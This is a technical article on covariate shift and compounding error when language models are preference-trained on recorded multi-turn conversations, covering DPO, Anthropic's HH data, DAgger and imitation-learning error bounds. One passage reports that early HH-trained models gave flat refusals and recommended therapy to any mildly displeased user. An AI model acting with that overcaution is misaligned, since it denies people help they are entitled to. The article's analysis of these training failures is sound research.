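# Covariate shift and compounding error in offline multi-turn preference training

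## How conversations become preference data, and which conversations are missing

In preference training, developers adjust a language model so that people like its replies better. Human raters, or another model in their place, compare two replies and mark the better one, and training then makes replies like it more probable. In offline multi-turn preference training, these comparisons come from a fixed set of recorded conversations in which an earlier model wrote the assistant's side. The model in training soon writes differently from that earlier model, and its users respond differently as a result. By the third or fourth exchange, the conversation may be unlike any in the data.

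Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Here the input is the conversation so far. Compounding error means that one bad reply may make another more likely, so total error may grow faster than linearly with the length of the conversation. Both ideas come from imitation learning, the study of machines that copy recorded demonstrations. Researchers in that field derived error bounds that grow with the square of the number of steps, and devised an algorithm, DAgger, to avoid them. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applied the argument to dialogue and proposed a training method, REFUEL, as a remedy.

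### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Gao and colleagues frame the problem as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choices that have delayed consequences. A user opens with a message $x_1$, the assistant replies with $y_1$, the user responds with $x_2$, and so on until the assistant has spoken $H$ times, where $H$ is the horizon. The assistant receives a single reward for the whole transcript, and only at the end.

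The history, or state, at turn $h$ is everything written up to and including the user's latest message:

$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$$

A policy $\pi$ is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y_h \mid s_h)$ to each possible reply $y_h$ given the history $s_h$. The user's next message $x_{h+1}$ is also random. It comes from a distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$ that nobody controls, and the same reply may bring thanks from one person and a complaint from another.

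Let $d_h^{\pi}$ be the distribution of histories at turn $h$ when policy $\pi$ has written the assistant's earlier turns. The assistant has not said anything before the first turn, so $d_1^{\pi}$ is the same for every policy. From the second turn on, the distribution depends on $\pi$, and the argument about covariate shift relies on this dependence.

Producing a history is the roll-in. It can mean taking a transcript from a dataset or letting the current model talk with a user up to turn $h$. Playing the conversation on from a given reply to its end is a rollout. The Q-value of a reply is the average final reward over all the rollouts that could follow it:

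$$Q_h^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_{H+1}) \;\big|\; s_h,\ y_h,\ \text{then } \pi \text{ to the end} \,\big]$$

where $s_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation. If three rollouts after the same reply score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their mean of 0.8 is an estimate of its Q-value. Language models make it easy to go back and try a second reply, since one need only feed the partial transcript in again. The user is harder to rewind, and for that reason experimenters usually have another language model play the part.

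A reply's Q-value can differ a good deal from how good the reply looks when it is given. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Users normally want a direct answer, but here a question back to the user may serve them better. A rater who sees only the two candidate replies can't tell, because that depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot then does with it. Lang and colleagues therefore ask for preferences between complete conversations. Raters then don't have to guess how the conversation will continue, but a single verdict on $H$ replies doesn't show which of them led to it.

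### From preferences to the DPO loss

Most preference training uses comparisons of single replies. The older recipe has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores replies as people would, and then use reinforcement learning to make the policy score highly. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ after prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

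$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%. In the second step the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much the policy $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a given prompt $x$, it is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

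Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

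$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability of a reply under that policy divided by its probability under the reference, and $\beta$ times the ratio's logarithm acts as an implicit reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_w$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss higher when that probability is low. The two policies are identical when training starts, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected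 one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference in rewards becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

The subscript under the expectation matters most for multi-turn use because it shows that the prompt and both replies come from $\mathcal{D}$. In this calculation, the policy only assigns probabilities to existing text and never writes a reply that a user then answers.

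The KL penalty has the same limit. Lang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between whole conversations under two policies is a sum over turns,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)[s_h]\right]$$

in which the histories $s_h$ are those that $\pi$ itself reaches. (The user's messages drop out because both policies face the same user.) The single-turn objective averages the penalty over recorded prompts instead. A model can stay close to its starting point on every recorded history and still have moved far from it on histories that nobody recorded.

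### How a chat log becomes training pairs

The best-known public dataset of this kind is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each assistant turn, the interface offered two replies, the worker picked one, and the chat continued from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

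The replies came from a mixture of policies. In the first tranche (44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness), the model behaved much like a plain language model shown examples of good dialogue. In the second (52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness), the model typically drafted 16 replies and an early reward model selected among them. The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning and that the team replaced roughly every week.

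Human choices also shaped every conversation history. In the helpfulness chats, each earlier assistant turn was the reply a person had preferred over an alternative. A deployed assistant gives only one reply, so without this selection even the model that collected the data would probably have produced somewhat worse histories than those in the dataset.

In the harmlessness chats, by contrast, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and were instructed to pick the more harmful reply, from which the conversation then continued. These data therefore contain few examples of what a user says after a thoughtful refusal, or of what the assistant should say next. Bai and colleagues wrote that, as a result, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request would look like past the first turn. They also reported that some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who voiced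 the slightest displeasure. They offered a second explanation, that flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Still, this is an early, documented case of a collection procedure leaving out the histories that a well-behaved model would produce.

Gao and colleagues describe the standard way to convert such logs for a single-turn method: take the conversation $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_H, y_H$, treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt $x$, and train only $y_H$. A chat with four comparisons can supply four records, each cut off after a different turn, but each record is a separate problem with a fixed history and no later turns. The main appeal is that existing training code runs on the records unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues describe HH in this format, as 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies. They tested DPO on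 dialogue using only the part of the test set with a single exchange, so their good result with a 2.8-billion-parameter model is for $H = 1$, where histories cannot shift.

The practice was still in use in 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes multi-turn preference pairs that "differed in only the last turn of the conversation". The stated reason, a sensible one, is that if two conversations differ at several turns, it is unclear which turn the preference is about. The histories are synthetic. In some, a model invents follow-up requests to itself, and in others, related questions or paraphrases of the original prompt are placed before it as earlier turns. The final replies also come from other models, with a stronger model writing the preferred reply and a weaker one writing the rejected reply.

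*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested data of this kind on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One of its two methods generates user messages independently of one another and stacks them into a conversation, so the simulated user never reacts to what the assistant said. The original request comes last so that its existing preference pair stays usable. A judge model compared Olmo 3's answer to a request late in a conversation with its answer to the same request asked without the preceding conversation. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations, both stacked and self-talk, to the DPO mixture raised the rate at which the judge preferred the late-conversation answer from 35.0% to 44.2%.

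So training on histories written by others is useful. But the test has a limit that matters for covariate shift. To hold conditions constant, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4 write the earlier assistant turns in every test conversation. They measured how well a model continues a conversation after GPT-4's competent replies, and did not test it on conversations containing its own earlier replies.

### Two mismatches

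Last-turn conversion makes training differ from use in two ways. The current model did not write the two candidate replies that training compares, and might give either of them a tiny probability. It also did not produce the conversation that led up to them. Gao and colleagues built three training set-ups that separate these two differences, all of which train only the last reply.

| Set-up | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns | Who wrote the compared replies | Mismatch that remains |
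|---|---|---|---|
| Last-turn offline | data-collecting policy | data-collecting policy | replies and histories |
| Last-turn mixed | data-collecting policy | current model | histories |
| Last-turn online | current model, talking with a simulated user | current model | none from the policy; the simulated user may differ from real ones |

DPO on a downloaded dataset belongs in the first row. The main procedure of Bai and colleagues belongs largely in the second, because they extracted the prompts from their comparisons, had the current policy write new replies to them, and scored those replies with the reward model. Only the replies in this kind of training are on-policy, though people often apply the term to the training as a whole. The conversation histories remain the old ones, however many new replies the policy writes.

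*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, similarly distinguishes the prefixes a policy tends to reach from the choices it tends to make once there, but at the level of tokens, the word fragments from which models build text. At this level, a fresh reply does remove some history mismatch, since each token now follows tokens the model itself chose, but it doesn't correct the mismatch in earlier turns.

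Replies from the current model are not always the better training material. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that training on replies from a more distant model sometimes improved results, and concluded that distribution shift is not the only factor in alignment and perhaps not the main one. It trained Zephyr-7B on replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate the effects of the replies' quality and diversity from the effect of which model wrote them. Bai and colleagues were similarly surprised that models more than fifty times smaller than their 52-billion-parameter ones still improved under a reward model trained on the large models' replies, though the small models' training was less stable. Both findings show that a model can learn from another model's good replies, but they are weak evidence about training on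 another model's conversation histories, because the model will not encounter those histories in its own conversations.

Collecting new conversations with the latest model updates both the replies and the histories in the dataset. Bai and colleagues did this in weekly rounds. They also ran a controlled comparison of two training runs on equally large datasets, one drawn only from the first tranche of data and the other split evenly across all three tranches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The comparison doesn't show how much the histories contributed, because the mixture also contained better replies and produced a different reward model. Bai and colleagues attributed the improvement to better coverage of high-quality replies.

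### A misunderstanding, in numbers

An invented example shows what the history mismatch can hide. Suppose that a few turns into any conversation, the assistant has either understood the request or is working from a misunderstanding. The data-collecting policy reached a misunderstanding in 5% of conversations, while the trained model reaches one in 30%. The trained model gives a bad reply half the time when it is working from a misunderstanding and 5% of the time otherwise.

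On the recorded histories its error rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 7.25\%$$

and on the histories it produces itself

$$0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 18.5\%$$

The model and its behavior in each kind of history are the same in both lines; only the weights on the kinds of history differ. A developer who samples fresh replies to the recorded histories and has them graded with perfect accuracy will still measure 7.25%.

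Training on the recorded histories also puts effort in the wrong place. If the developer cut the error rate in misunderstandings from 50% to 20%, the total error rate would fall by 1.5 percentage points on the recorded histories but by 9 points in use. The smaller figure makes it easy to pass over this improvement and polish ordinary replies instead. The ratio between the two gains is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a history is under one policy than under another. Here it is 0.30/0.05, or 6. If the data had contained no misunderstandings, the ratio would be infinite, and no reweighting of the records could reveal the problem.

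Lang and colleagues' clarifying question suggests one way training could make misunderstandings more common. Raters who judge single replies may favor a direct answer over a clarifying question, so the model learns to ask less and guess more, and some of its guesses are wrong. This could happen even if every pair in the data had a reasonable label.

Covariate shift can also lower the error rate. If the trained model reached a misunderstanding in only 1% of conversations, its error rate on its own histories would be 5.45%, lower than on the recorded ones. The shift does harm only when the model more often reaches histories where it makes more errors, and better training could well make it reach them less often.

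Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of a mathematics tutor trained on recorded lessons that show only expert tutoring. The tutor makes a small mistake in its first turn, the student objects or gets confused, and the conversation no longer resembles the recorded lessons. The tutor has had no practice at recovering, so it is prone to make things worse. Wang and colleagues call this policy-induced shift. Most real cases are less stark because the records are not flawless. Conversations between crowdworkers and the models of 2022 certainly include some misunderstandings, but they may not include enough of them, or enough of the kinds that a later model creates.

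### The claim to be tested

Let $\ell(s)$ be the chance that the trained model errs in history $s$. The gap between its error in use and its error on the data at turn $h$ is

$$G_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[\ell(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

The gap $G_h$ is 11.25 percentage points in the misunderstanding example. At the first turn it is zero, provided that users open with the same questions as in the data. Under covariate shift, $G_h$ can be large even when the training error is low, so a good score on recorded histories does not guarantee good conversation. The gap should also widen as $h$ increases, since each turn gives the two distributions another chance to diverge. This is only a tendency, because a patient user who corrects the assistant may bring the conversation back to histories like those in the data.

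Scores that fall over a conversation do not by themselves confirm either claim. Graf and colleagues found such a decline in tests where GPT-4 had written all the earlier assistant turns, so the tested models' own mistakes cannot have caused it. Longer transcripts may be harder to answer or rarer in training. A better test would train models identically except for who wrote the conversation histories in the training data, then have each model hold its own conversations and score every turn.

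## Compounding error in imitation learning: the theorems and their limits

Long before chatbots were trained on preferences, imitation learning researchers had worked out how much the gap between error on recorded data and error in use can reduce performance over a whole task. In imitation learning, an expert, such as a human driver, performs the task, and a dataset records each situation with the expert's action. Behavior cloning then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. In dialogue, the expert corresponds to the data-collecting policy and the situations to conversation histories. Here $H$ counts decisions of any kind.

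Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the error from copying an expert can grow with the square of $H$. They also tested remedies on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, they ruled out two simpler explanations for the learned driver's errors. A linear policy could drive well, so the network was not too small. Error on held-out data was close to training error, so the dataset was not too small either, which left covariate shift as the remaining explanation.

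### The H²ε bound

Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1 point, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over $H$ decisions and $\pi^*$ the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. The theorem, as restated by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

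$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + H^2\epsilon$$

The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake. Imagine that the learner and the expert start from the same situation and that all chance events turn out the same way for both. As long as the learner chooses what the expert would choose, the two runs are identical, and the learner meets only situations that the expert produces. So the chance that the first departure comes at step $h$ is at most $\epsilon_h$, the learner's error rate at that step in the expert's runs. After the departure, training error no longer tells us anything about the learner, which may lose a full point at that step and at every later one. Adding up the steps gives

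$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H-h+1)\,\epsilon_h \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\epsilon_h \;=\; H^2\epsilon$$

The bound has two factors of $H$ because the learner can make a mistake at any of $H$ steps, and each mistake can affect up to $H$ steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$, roughly half the bound. It reaches the full $H^2\epsilon$ only if all the mistakes fall at the first step.

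A game adapted from *Imitation Learning*, lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), comes close to this worst case. At each step the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses a button marked 0 or 1. The first correct button matches the picture. After that, the correct button is 0 if the picture matches the previous correct button and 1 if it differs. A learner that copies a flawless expert can rely on its own previous press, because the previous press was always correct in the expert's games. One slip then makes every later press wrong until a second slip cancels the first.

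If the learner slips with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, it is wrong at step $h$ whenever it has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^h\big)$. The expected number of mistakes over the whole game is therefore

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12$$

Ross and colleagues give this formula for a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. The table lists it with three other quantities at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

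| $H$ | Mistakes if none led to another ($H\epsilon$) | Mistakes in the button game | Cost if the first mistake ruins every later step | Upper bound ($H^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 25 |

A learner that agrees with the expert 99 times out of 100 thus gets almost a fifth of its answers wrong in a fifty-step game. In a very long game, it would be right about half the time, and its number of mistakes would again grow in proportion to $H$. Compounding matters much less in short tasks, multiplying the mistakes by only about three over five steps, compared with about nineteen over fifty. Many conversations are closer to five turns than to fifty.

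The quadratic dependence on $H$ also comes from summing the loss over every step. Gao and colleagues give a conversation one reward at the end, and if that reward lies between 0 and 1, a mistake can reduce it by at most 1. The same proof then bounds the loss by $H\epsilon$, which also bounds the probability that the learner ever departs from the expert. As a fraction of the highest possible score, though, the bound is the same in both cases.

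### DAgger

The proof must assume the worst after the first mistake because the learner has had no training on the states that follow. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to provide that training when the expert remains available to answer questions.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert notes the action he or she would have taken there, but the learner's own action determines what happens next.
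3. The developer adds these situations and the expert's answers to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
4. The learner trains again on the whole dataset and returns to step 2. After $N$ rounds the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In one variant, the expert makes some of the decisions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. This can save effort because early policies make many mistakes and reach situations that later ones will never see. But Ross and colleagues found that letting the learner make every decision after the first round often worked best.

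The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of prediction when the problem may change from round to round. In DAgger, each round's problem consists of the situations that the current policy reaches. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for suitable losses, which in the theorem are bounded and strongly convex. Each policy's loss in its own round is its error on the situations it reaches, so if the average loss is low, at least one policy must do well on its own situations.

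To turn this into a bound on total cost, replace the expert with the learner one step at a time. Compare a run in which the learner makes the first $h-1$ decisions with one in which it makes the first $h$, and let the expert finish both. They differ by a single choice, in a situation that the learner itself reached. Let $u$ be the most that a single choice of this kind can cost. In terms of Q-values, with the reward counting the points that the policy keeps,

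$$u = \max_{s,\,y}\Big[\,Q^{\pi^*}\!\big(s, \pi^*(s)\big) - Q^{\pi^*}(s, y)\Big]$$

Each of the $H$ replacements costs at most $u$ times the chance that the learner departs from the expert at that step. For DAgger, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, the result is

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u H \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $H$, and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the model class achieves over all the situations from the $N$ rounds.

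$\epsilon_N$ covers a wider range of situations than the $\epsilon$ of the copying bound and may be much larger. In the button game, a learner that looks only at the current picture and its own last press can't tell whether it is on track, so the expert's corrections would seem to contradict one another and $\epsilon_N$ would be high. A learner that also sees all the earlier pictures can work out the right button from them, so its $\epsilon_N$ could be close to zero.

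### Recovery, and what it means in a conversation

An expert who takes over the button game after any number of wrong presses can answer correctly at once, so $u = 1$. A learner with a 1% error rate in the situations it reaches itself would then make 0.5 mistakes in fifty steps, compared with 9.4 for the learner that only copied. If one wrong press instead forfeited all the remaining points, $u$ would rise to 50 and $uH\epsilon$ would be 25, the same as the copying bound. Interaction gives no better guarantee in that case because even the expert cannot recover the lost points.

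In a conversation, $u$ is the largest fall in expected reward when an assistant gives one bad reply and an ideal assistant takes over from the next turn. For example, an assistant might misread the request at turn three of a ten-turn conversation that earns a point for each useful reply. If the user objects and the ideal assistant answers the real question at turn four, the conversation loses one point. If the ideal assistant must first ask what the user meant, it loses two. If no mistake loses more than two points, $u = 2$, and an error rate of 1% on the assistant's own histories lowers the reward by at most 0.2 points, while the bound for copying is 1 point.

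Other mistakes are harder to repair. A user may lose patience and leave, an assistant with access to files may delete one that has no backup, and a tutor who gives away the solution can't take it back. Recovery also depends on whether the assistant can detect the mistake. An ideal assistant can find an arithmetic slip by rereading the transcript, but if it has misread the user's purpose and the user politely goes along, it may have no sign that anything is wrong.

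The size of $u$ also depends on how the judge scores the conversation, so the same assistant and users can have a small $u$ under one reward and a large one under another. If the judge scores only whether the user has the right answer by the end, an early mistake may barely lower the score, but a mistake in the last turn can't be corrected. If a single false statement anywhere fails the whole conversation, no later reply can restore the score, and $u$ equals the full reward.

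Because $u$ is a maximum, one irreparable reply is enough to make it large, even if the model almost never gives that reply. The step-by-step argument also works with the average harm from the mistakes the learner actually makes, which is probably a better guide to ordinary chat. With either measure, DAgger needs a human expert or a stronger model to supply the right reply in each faulty conversation.

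### A worst case that questions to the expert do not help

Ross and Bagnell's original example does not prove that every learner must do badly. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the learner in it errs by assumption, and that behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly on the same task after seeing a single run. They therefore asked how well any algorithm can do with $n$ recorded runs on a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states and no other restrictions. In the worst case, even the best algorithm falls short of the expert by order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$, and plain behavior cloning achieves this when the expert is deterministic.

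In their hardest task, the expert's action in each state leads to a new state drawn from a fixed distribution, while every other action leads to a state with no reward for the rest of the run. Most states have a probability of only about $1/n$, so $n$ runs may easily miss them, and the right action at one step gives no information about the right action at another. A learner therefore has to guess in unseen states. At each step, the probability that it reaches such a state and guesses wrong is of order $|\mathcal{S}|/n$, and the first wrong guess loses all the remaining reward.

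Querying the expert does not help here. Once the learner deviates from the expert, it enters the dead end, where further queries are useless. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data as a recording. This agrees with DAgger's bound, because $u$ is close to $H$ when an early mistake is irreversible. When mistakes are reversible, the lower bound does not rule out a benefit from interaction.

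*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the shortfall grows more slowly when the learner knows in advance how the world responds to each action. Its algorithm copies the expert in every recorded situation and elsewhere picks actions so that the situations it reaches later will be distributed like the expert's. The shortfall then grows as $H^{3/2}$, which at $H = 50$ means a factor of about 354 instead of 2,500. The paper also proves that no algorithm does better in general once there are three or more situations. It compares recovery to steering back onto a road, which requires knowing how the car responds. An assistant would need to know how users respond to replies that the records do not contain, which a user simulator can only approximate.

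### When copying avoids the quadratic cost

In the lottery task, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so learning the rule for one step does not help with the next. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behavior cloning avoids quadratic growth in error for a deterministic expert if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and the complexity of that class does not grow with $H$. Language models usually meet the second condition because they use the same parameters for every reply.

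A simple case shows why this works. Suppose that the class holds $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, none of which acts at random, and that one of them is the expert's. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with the expert anywhere in $n$ recorded runs. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a share $p$ of all runs survives this test with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every survivor has

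$$p \;\le\; \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.18%. It doesn't depend on the horizon, so the learner leaves the expert's path in at most 0.18% of runs whether they have five steps or five hundred. Each time it leaves, it loses at most $R$, the highest possible total reward.

The result is compatible with the $H^2\epsilon$ bound, whose derivation multiplies the per-step error rate by $H$ to bound the chance of any mistake during a run. This can overestimate that chance when mistakes cluster in a few runs. Suppose that over 1,000 runs of 50 steps a learner departs from the expert 50 times, an error rate of 0.1%. If the departures fall in 50 different runs, they spoil 5% of the runs, the figure the multiplication gives, but if they all fall in one run, they spoil only 0.1%. Foster and colleagues bound the share of spoiled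 runs directly, so they don't have to assume that the mistakes are spread out.

Real training rarely reaches perfect agreement with the data, so their main theorem concerns the log loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

where $a_h^i$ is the expert's action at step $h$ of run $i$ and $s_h^i$ the situation. Developers use the same loss for next-token prediction and for fine-tuning a model on recorded replies. Minimizing it is equivalent to making the recorded runs, taken as wholes, as probable as possible. For a deterministic expert, the learner's shortfall is at most $8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is linear in $H$ when every step can earn a point, and does not depend on $H$ when there is a single reward between 0 and 1.

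The log loss is also robust to imperfect training. If the optimizer stops short of the minimum by a small amount per run, the extra drop in performance is proportional to $R$ times that amount. The extra drop can be $H$ times larger when the learner instead minimizes the number of disagreements with the expert.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm, with or without access to the expert, can improve on the linear rate in general, even for tasks with $u = 1$. But if every step has its own parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the quadratic dependence on $H$ returns. DAgger can then reduce this dependence from $H^2$ to $uH$, the advantage that earlier work had found.

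Random experts are harder to copy. One recorded action reveals what a deterministic expert always does in that situation, but a random expert's probabilities have to be estimated from many. The main term in the shortfall becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's Q-values vary with its random choices. Halving the error now takes about four times as much data, where for a deterministic expert twice as much would do. Since $\sigma^2$ is at most $R^2$, a single reward between 0 and 1 still gives a bound without $H$. With a point at stake in every step, the number of runs needed to come within a fixed distance of the expert can grow as $H^2$, and questioning the expert does not help in the worst case. The growth is linear again if no single action, better or worse than the expert's usual choice, changes the expected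 reward by more than a constant. Recoverability can thus make copying easier even when nobody collects new data. The random case is the relevant one for dialogue, because chatbots normally sample their replies.

### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying $H$ while keeping the number of expert runs fixed. In each test the expert was a trained network, and the learner had the same architecture with fresh random weights, which guaranteed that the model class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at or below 1 for every $H$.

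Raising $H$ from 50 to 500 left the learner's shortfall about the same in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and reduced it slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. Longer runs contain more examples, which may explain the improvement. In a small driving game with obstacles, performance got slightly worse as $H$ grew.

The only language task gave the least favorable result. A small GPT-2-style transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order by imitating another such model, and its shortfall clearly grew with $H$. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences need a more complex expert and therefore a richer model class. They found that the combined size of the expert's weights also grew with $H$, which is consistent with their theory, though it is only a rough proxy for complexity. Long conversations may well resemble the bracket task more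 than the walking task, because each new turn can add something to keep track of.

The log loss also had no clear benefit in practice, since squared error did about as well in the walking and driving tasks. In the walking task, though, the log loss on held-out expert runs predicted well how much reward the learner would earn on its own, and squared error predicted it less reliably. A developer who meets the theorem's conditions can therefore learn something about performance in use from recorded data alone.

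Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons mostly unrelated to $H$. In their two-step example, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but the effects of a wrong first action are easy to correct at the second step. A learner restricted to recordings has to master the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead. Similarly, an assistant might do better by learning to clear up a misunderstanding than by learning to reproduce every subtlety of an expert's opening reply.

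### When the model class does not contain the expert

The condition that the class contains the expert is hard to meet outside an experiment. A small model may be unable to imitate a large one exactly, and no model reproduces the mixture of people and programs that wrote the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens then. They treat each token as a step, so that $H$ is the length of the text, and compare distributions over complete sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

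$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_{o}\Big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2$$

where $o$ runs over all sequences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same sequence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of two models differ by at most $D$.

The best model in the class is at some squared distance $D^2_{\min}$ from the expert. Even with unlimited data, next-token prediction may produce a model whose squared distance is larger by a factor of order $H$. This factor can be unbounded when some models give almost no probability to things the expert does. If $D^2_{\min} = 0.0001$, the best model's expected reward is within 0.01 of the expert's. A squared distance 100 times larger, 0.01, would only guarantee an expected reward within 0.1.

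Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method that builds the model one step at a time can guarantee an error amplification factor below order $H$. This includes Forward training, an interactive forerunner of DAgger that removes the history mismatch by training each step's policy on the situations that the earlier steps' policies produce. Their proof uses an extreme construction, with separate parameters for every step and a best model whose distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. They also showed that the data contain enough information to keep the factor constant, but the estimator that does so compares whole-sequence probabilities between pairs of models and is impractical to compute for large model classes.

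In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an efficient algorithm that reduces the amplification factor from order $H$ to order $\sqrt{H}$ for a simplified class of models, with two possible tokens and fixed features. For a text of 10,000 tokens, this lowers the factor from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. The algorithm gives less weight to a few unusual sequences that would otherwise pull the fit away from all the others. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better for models of every size. It is not yet known whether the same limit applies to large transformers, which learn their own features.

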